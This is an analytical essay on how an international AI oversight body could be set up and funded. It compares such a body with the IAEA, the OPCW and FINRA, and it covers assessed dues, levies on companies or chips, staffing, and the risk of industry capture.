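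Access to computing power helps a government decide how to vote mainly by letting it test models. A government that cannot examine a model has to rely on what the developer or a larger state says about it, and will find it hard to judge a proposed rule. French President Emmanuel Macron made much the same argument in the General Assembly, saying that countries must build their own capacity to audit models instead of depending on a few private companies. He also said that France intended to take part in the AI race.

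Spreading chips makes it harder to control who can train a powerful model. Regional pools would reduce this problem, because an inspector could check one shared data centre more easily than twenty national ones. Access to a pool could also depend on accepting inspection, much as access to nuclear technology does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Developing countries might object to this condition because the leading states have accepted no such inspection of their own data centres.

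This bargaining helps explain WAICO's appeal. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in AI. China offers training, open models and a formal vote. Altman's forum would offer access to frontier models, which may be better, but under American leadership. A poor country may reasonably care more about which offer arrives first than about these differences.

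### Guterres's deadline

In Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He had called for a similar framework in September, but without the deadline. He wanted countries to have a shared understanding of the risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

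A year is enough for governments to agree on definitions and a reporting form, but probably not on a treaty with inspectors. A similar time limit was one reason the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency in 2024. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the members, including the United States, which has rejected global governance, and China, which supports a framework but has just founded its own organisation.

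Amodei had suggested an easier starting point to the Security Council in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. Under a 1972 convention, almost every state has already promised not to develop biological weapons. That convention has no inspectorate, so another ban would add little without verification, which is the part states disagree on.

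### Whether a body needs both powers

A body without the United States and China would lack authority over most of the computing power used for frontier AI. It could not order either country to slow down, and if its own members slowed down, the two leaders would move further ahead. Such a body would be nearly useless for the task that OpenAI described in June 2026.

The record of other agreements is more encouraging for coalitions. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years before joining in 1992. Far more countries now follow the standards of the G7's Financial Action Task Force than helped write them. But both coalitions included the United States from the beginning and controlled something outsiders needed, such as nuclear supplies or access to banks. The 1997 treaty banning landmines had neither advantage. Most of the world joined it, but the United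 States, China and Russia never did.

A coalition of other states would have some leverage over AI. It could refuse to let companies sell untested models to its citizens, and a developer might prefer one test accepted in thirty countries to thirty different ones. Banks and hospitals, at least, would be unlikely to break the law to use an untested model. If the coalition included the Netherlands, it could also withhold ASML's lithography machines. Doing so against the United States would be very risky for a country that relies on American protection, and ASML depends on American parts. Restricting market access is therefore more realistic, but it applies only to released models, not to what companies do inside their laboratories.

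If an American group and WAICO became rival coalitions, each could write useful standards without seeing inside the other's laboratories. Fu warned the Security Council about incompatible technical standards, which WAICO could help create if only its own members adopted its rules. The blocs need not be completely separate. Kenya has joined WAICO and also belongs to the network of safety institutes on which OpenAI wanted to build its American-led standards. Countries that belong to both could press each side to accept the same tests.

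Incident reporting is the most promising place to try this. The September channel between Washington and Beijing covers it, as do the Paris Call and OpenAI's standards plan, and Guterres, speaking in Barbados, asked for more openness about incidents. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that countries needed a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. A small coalition could write that definition without permission from the United States or China. If it worked well, the two countries could adopt it for their own channel and give up very little, since neither would have to let inspectors into its laboratories or slow down its companies.

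## Funding, staff and independence

Governments could agree on a common definition of an AI incident in a few meetings, but licensing and inspection would need permanent staff and a great deal of computing power. Whoever paid for them might gain influence over the results.

### What existing inspectorates cost

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, or roughly $485 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Nuclear verification, which is mainly safeguards, receives €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. The agency employs about 2,500 people. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) puts the number of inspectors at about 800, but that figure probably covers the whole safeguards department, including analysts and technicians.

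The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, is much smaller, with about 500 staff. Its members approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025), and planned 210 inspections of industrial sites for the year. Verification therefore takes about two-fifths of the budget at both organisations. An AI body that divided $500 million the same way would have $200 million for inspection and testing.

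The national offices that test frontier models have had less money. Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. Congress set aside $10 million in 2024 for the predecessor of CAISI, the office that OpenAI now wants to lead work on international standards.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, more than 14 times the IAEA's current regular budget. An inspectorate would not need to spend as much, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 chips for a year. Inspectors could run many tests on these chips, but would need almost 17 months to repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

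### Dues that members must pay

Most international bodies rely at least partly on assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that members must pay. The UN sets these shares every three years, using a formula that includes national income and other economic data. The United States' share of the regular budget is currently 22%, China's is 20% and Japan's is 6.9%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

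Mandatory contributions should stop rich members from buying influence, because they owe the money whatever the organisation does, but a large member can still gain influence by withholding it. In May 2026 the UN said the United States owed it more than $4 billion, including $2.04 billion for the regular budget, though the US government put the total much lower. In August the Trump administration was preparing to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. By 30 September the debt to the regular budget had fallen to $1.31 billion, or 38% of a year's budget. The drop is about what one would expect if the payment went through.

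Some of this debt comes from differences between the American and UN financial years. But the United States has also withheld about $153.4 million over policy disagreements, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, which it accuses of bias against Israel. A government that disliked an AI body's investigation of one of its companies could also withhold money, or it could leave the body and owe nothing more. In January 2026 President Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations.

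JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human* (2026) reports that China paid its UN dues months late and attributes the delay largely to a desire for control over UN affairs, though that motive is hard to prove. Whatever the motive, an organisation cannot safely hire people with money that may not arrive until December. Many smaller members are late too. By mid-July only 120 of the 193 members had paid in full for the year, and 65 of those had paid at least 30 days after the deadline.

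The UN's 2026 budget was 15% smaller than the year before, and the UN planned to abolish about 2,900 posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. An accounting rule had made its cash shortage worse. Until the General Assembly changed the rule in June, the UN had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The founders of an AI body could avoid this problem by letting it keep any surplus as a reserve.

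Inspectorates have been just as vulnerable. IAEA members still owed €124.2 million when they discussed the 2025 accounts in May 2026, nearly a third of that year's dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June, more than half the members had not paid, and the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Its inspectors were still working in September, however.

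*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States was in arrears, and would pause operational activities in December. The shortfall of about €21 million was more than twice the €8 million to €9 million that members had set as a target for the reserve. Several new frontier models could come out during a similar pause at an AI inspectorate.

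Governments can also weaken an inspectorate by freezing its budget, even if they pay on time. IAEA members kept the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, with no allowance for inflation, even though the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. The EU warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that repeated freezes would eventually affect the agency's work, but it supported another one for the sake of consensus.

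### A budget of $500 million

If every UN member joined an AI body with a budget of $500 million, close to the IAEA's, and they divided the cost by the UN's current scale of assessments, the United States would owe $110 million, China $100 million, Japan $34.5 million and the other 190 members $255.5 million between them.

In this hypothetical case, the body also starts the year without a reserve, and all members pay their dues on 1 January except those that withhold the full amount.

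| Who withholds | Missing money | When the body runs out | Rise in other members' dues needed to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110 million | 11 October | 28% |
| China | $100 million | 19 October | 25% |
| Both | $210 million | 30 July | 72% |

If the United States withheld its share and the other members covered it in proportion to their own, China would pay about $128 million, more than a quarter of the budget. An American government that withheld money to weaken the body could therefore strengthen China's position in it. If China withheld its share and the others covered it in the same way, the American bill would rise to $137.5 million, or 27.5% of the budget. Congress would probably refuse to pay that, since a 1994 law already caps the American share of UN peacekeeping at 25%.

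A reserve could cover a short gap in funding. The IAEA's staff have proposed one equal to a twelfth of the regular budget. For the AI body, that would be about $42 million, enough for one more month but less than two-fifths of the annual American share. The usual penalty for non-payment is the loss of a member's vote, which the UN and the IAEA impose only after about two years of arrears. Under the same rule, the United States could withhold $220 million before losing its vote.

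### Donations and fees

Governments can also make voluntary contributions, which provide nearly three-quarters of the UN's funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Donors increasingly earmark this money for particular activities. An AI body that relied on such donations might have plenty of money for testing whether models can help make biological weapons, which worries every government, and very little for examining the donors' own companies. A donor that lost interest could stop paying without breaking any obligation, and the project would end.

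The IAEA depends on donations for some important work. Its 2026 plans include €159.4 million of operational activities that the regular budget cannot cover, and the EU considers the agency's nuclear security work overly reliant on outside funding. Donations suit tasks that can wait, such as training officials in poorer countries, but inspections required by a treaty should not depend on them.

An international AI regulator could fund itself by charging developers a fee for each application or test. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets more than 90% of its income from users of its patent and trademark services. If a company stopped paying, the AI regulator could refuse to process its application.

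But charging a fee for each release would reduce the body's income whenever it slowed development. If it delayed half the year's new models, it would lose up to half its fees just when it needed to study those models. Its managers would notice this even if no company threatened them. An annual fee based on a developer's size would avoid the problem, provided the developer still had to pay during a pause.

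### A levy on companies or chips

A levy, in effect a small compulsory tax, would go further in this direction. The rate is the budget divided by the total spending that it covers. Assume that it covers five frontier companies, and that each spends $20 billion a year on computing. The total is $100 billion, so the rate would be

$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5%.

Each company would pay $100 million. The rate would be about 1.4% if average spending were $7 billion, what OpenAI spent in 2024, and 0.2% if it were $50 billion. The spending figures are assumptions about the five companies as a group, but the rate stays low across a wide range of spending.

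The levy could instead fall on chips. Charging about $25 a year for each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would raise about $500 million. The annual charge would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $31,000 price per Nvidia H100 used in the earlier examples. Inspectors could collect it through the chip registry, and the owner of an unregistered chip would owe unpaid tax and might also be violating the treaty. However, hospitals and weather forecasters would also have to pay unless the treaty exempted small owners.

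A charge on each training run would target the risk better, but it would give developers a reason to report fewer or smaller runs, and inspectors need honest reports more than money. Revenue from the charge would also fall as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for training.

Both of the other levies would grow with the industry, unlike a frozen government budget. But the regulator would still depend on governments. If each state collected the money and passed it on, a hostile state could keep it, just as it can withhold dues. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers partly avoid this problem. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay the funds directly, though their governments report how much oil they received. An AI treaty could copy this and make payment a condition of buying more chips. Belfield has proposed that governments deny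 large concentrations of chips to developers that reject regulation.

Direct payment by the companies would make the body more dependent on them. If one of the five refused to pay, the body would lose $100 million, as much as if China withheld its dues under the UN scale.

### Recruiting people who could earn more elsewhere

A body with enough money might still struggle to find staff. In 2025 Britain's institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic was offering some researchers base salaries of more than $300,000, not including shares. The gap was far wider for the people companies wanted most. In June of that year, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Five such bonuses would use up the AI body's entire budget.

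Most inspectors would not receive such offers. Suppose the body needs 200 specialists in testing frontier models, and matching industry pay would cost $1 million a year for each. The total of $200 million would use up the verification share, leaving nothing for computing power, travel or other inspectors. At $300,000 each, the specialists would cost $60 million, which the body could afford, but it would lose some of the best candidates.

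UN pay rules could make it difficult to pay even $300,000. The EU wanted the IAEA to follow any changes to staff benefits made under the International Civil Service Commission, which oversees pay and conditions across the UN system. The agency has already looked for savings in those benefits, and the EU hoped that cuts to the growing cost of retired employees' health insurance would not hurt recruitment. An AI body outside the UN system could set its own salaries, though finance ministers might object to paying inspectors more than they earn themselves.

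Some people would take a lower salary for this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, echoed his concerns. A regulator would need many more people than these two, and a company might reasonably ask whether someone who had publicly accused it of recklessness could inspect it impartially. Governments could also lend experts, as they do to the IAEA. That would be cheap, but the experts would probably expect to return to the government that lent them.

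Security clearance, a government's permission to see secret information, is a separate obstacle. A national regulator can check the background of its own citizens, but no clearance would satisfy both the United States and China, and either might suspect an inspector from the other of spying. Under IAEA agreements, states can refuse particular inspectors. Iran used this right in September 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI treaty would have to limit such refusals, or a government could exclude every inspector who understood the models. The treaty could, for example, allow each state a fixed number of refusals a year and treat any more as a failure to cooperate.

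Staff who moved between the body and the companies would create a more ordinary conflict of interest, because an inspector who hopes to join a company has a reason not to offend it. The body could make new staff sell their shares in AI companies and, for perhaps two years after they leave, forbid them to work for any company they had inspected. The field moves so fast that a two-year ban would deter good applicants unless the body paid them for part of it. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which prevents them from spending a whole career there but also means that experienced inspectors have to look for their next job while they are still inspecting.

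### The brokers' regulator as a model

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that industry provide most of the money for a new American standards body. He argued that funding had to be substantial to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokers. Although this is called "self-regulation", most firms that trade securities for the public have to join. They pay fees that depend on their income, staff and trading, and FINRA can examine, fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

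Hassabis's version would be voluntary at first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The process would later become a condition of deployment in the United States, which would bring it close to a licence. Six days after confirming its work on the idea, OpenAI said its own proposed international standards would not include approval requirements, so the three companies may disagree on the most important part.

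In July, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal for a national body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. An international body would face the same choice between government money with political conditions and company money with commercial ones.

### When the regulated companies pay

The main objection to industry funding is that regulators come to serve those who fund them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Sellers could choose the agency they expected to be most generous, and the agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later failed.

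Unlike a rating agency, FINRA has no more lenient competitor that a broker could choose instead. An AI body with compulsory fees and no competitors would have the same protection. A scheme in which each developer picked and paid its own evaluator would look much more like the credit-rating market. Who chooses the evaluator therefore matters, perhaps more than who ultimately pays.

But FINRA has thousands of members, and few could harm it much by leaving. A frontier AI body might depend on five companies that know more about the technology than it does and employ most of the people it would like to hire. Even if none of them threatened to withhold money, its managers would have reason to keep those companies happy.

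FINRA tries to protect its independence by having more public governors than industry governors on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among the public members gradually lead the board to neglect the public's priorities. An AI body could require public governors to disclose their investments, exclude candidates who recently worked for the companies, bar governors from working for them later, and replace governors at fixed intervals. It would still have to find people who understood frontier models but hadn't worked for the few companies that build them.

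The Council on Foreign Relations recommends splitting the work into three separately funded functions. The people who define what counts as "safe" and "tested" would receive no industry funding. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. Evaluation would have its own structure and finances.

This is a better safeguard than a balanced board alone, because no company could threaten the standards by cutting off its payments. But most neutral money would have to come from governments, which have not paid reliably. Companies that supplied the testing equipment could also gain the influence over measurement that Khan saw in OpenAI's blueprint. If they paid for excellent tools to detect hacking ability and poor ones to detect loss of control, the standards would probably also be stronger on hacking than on loss of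 control, even if no company had helped write them.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected more to the companies' control than to their money. He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so he has his own interest in the matter. Still, a smaller developer could end up paying fees to a body whose tests its largest rivals had designed, and its licence to operate could depend on those tests. Seats for smaller developers and for customers would help but would not give the public a majority.

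The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Hiring foreign staff would add to worries about spying, but without them other countries would have less reason to trust the body's findings.

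An international body could depend less on any one payer by funding its board and standards from assessed dues, and its inspections and testing from a compulsory levy. It would assign the evaluators itself. Fines would not fund any of this work, so that nobody could accuse inspectors of looking for violations to balance the budget. A larger reserve would help most. Under the assumptions used earlier, a first-year levy of 1% instead of 0.5% would add $500 million to the reserve, enough to replace the American dues for more than four years.
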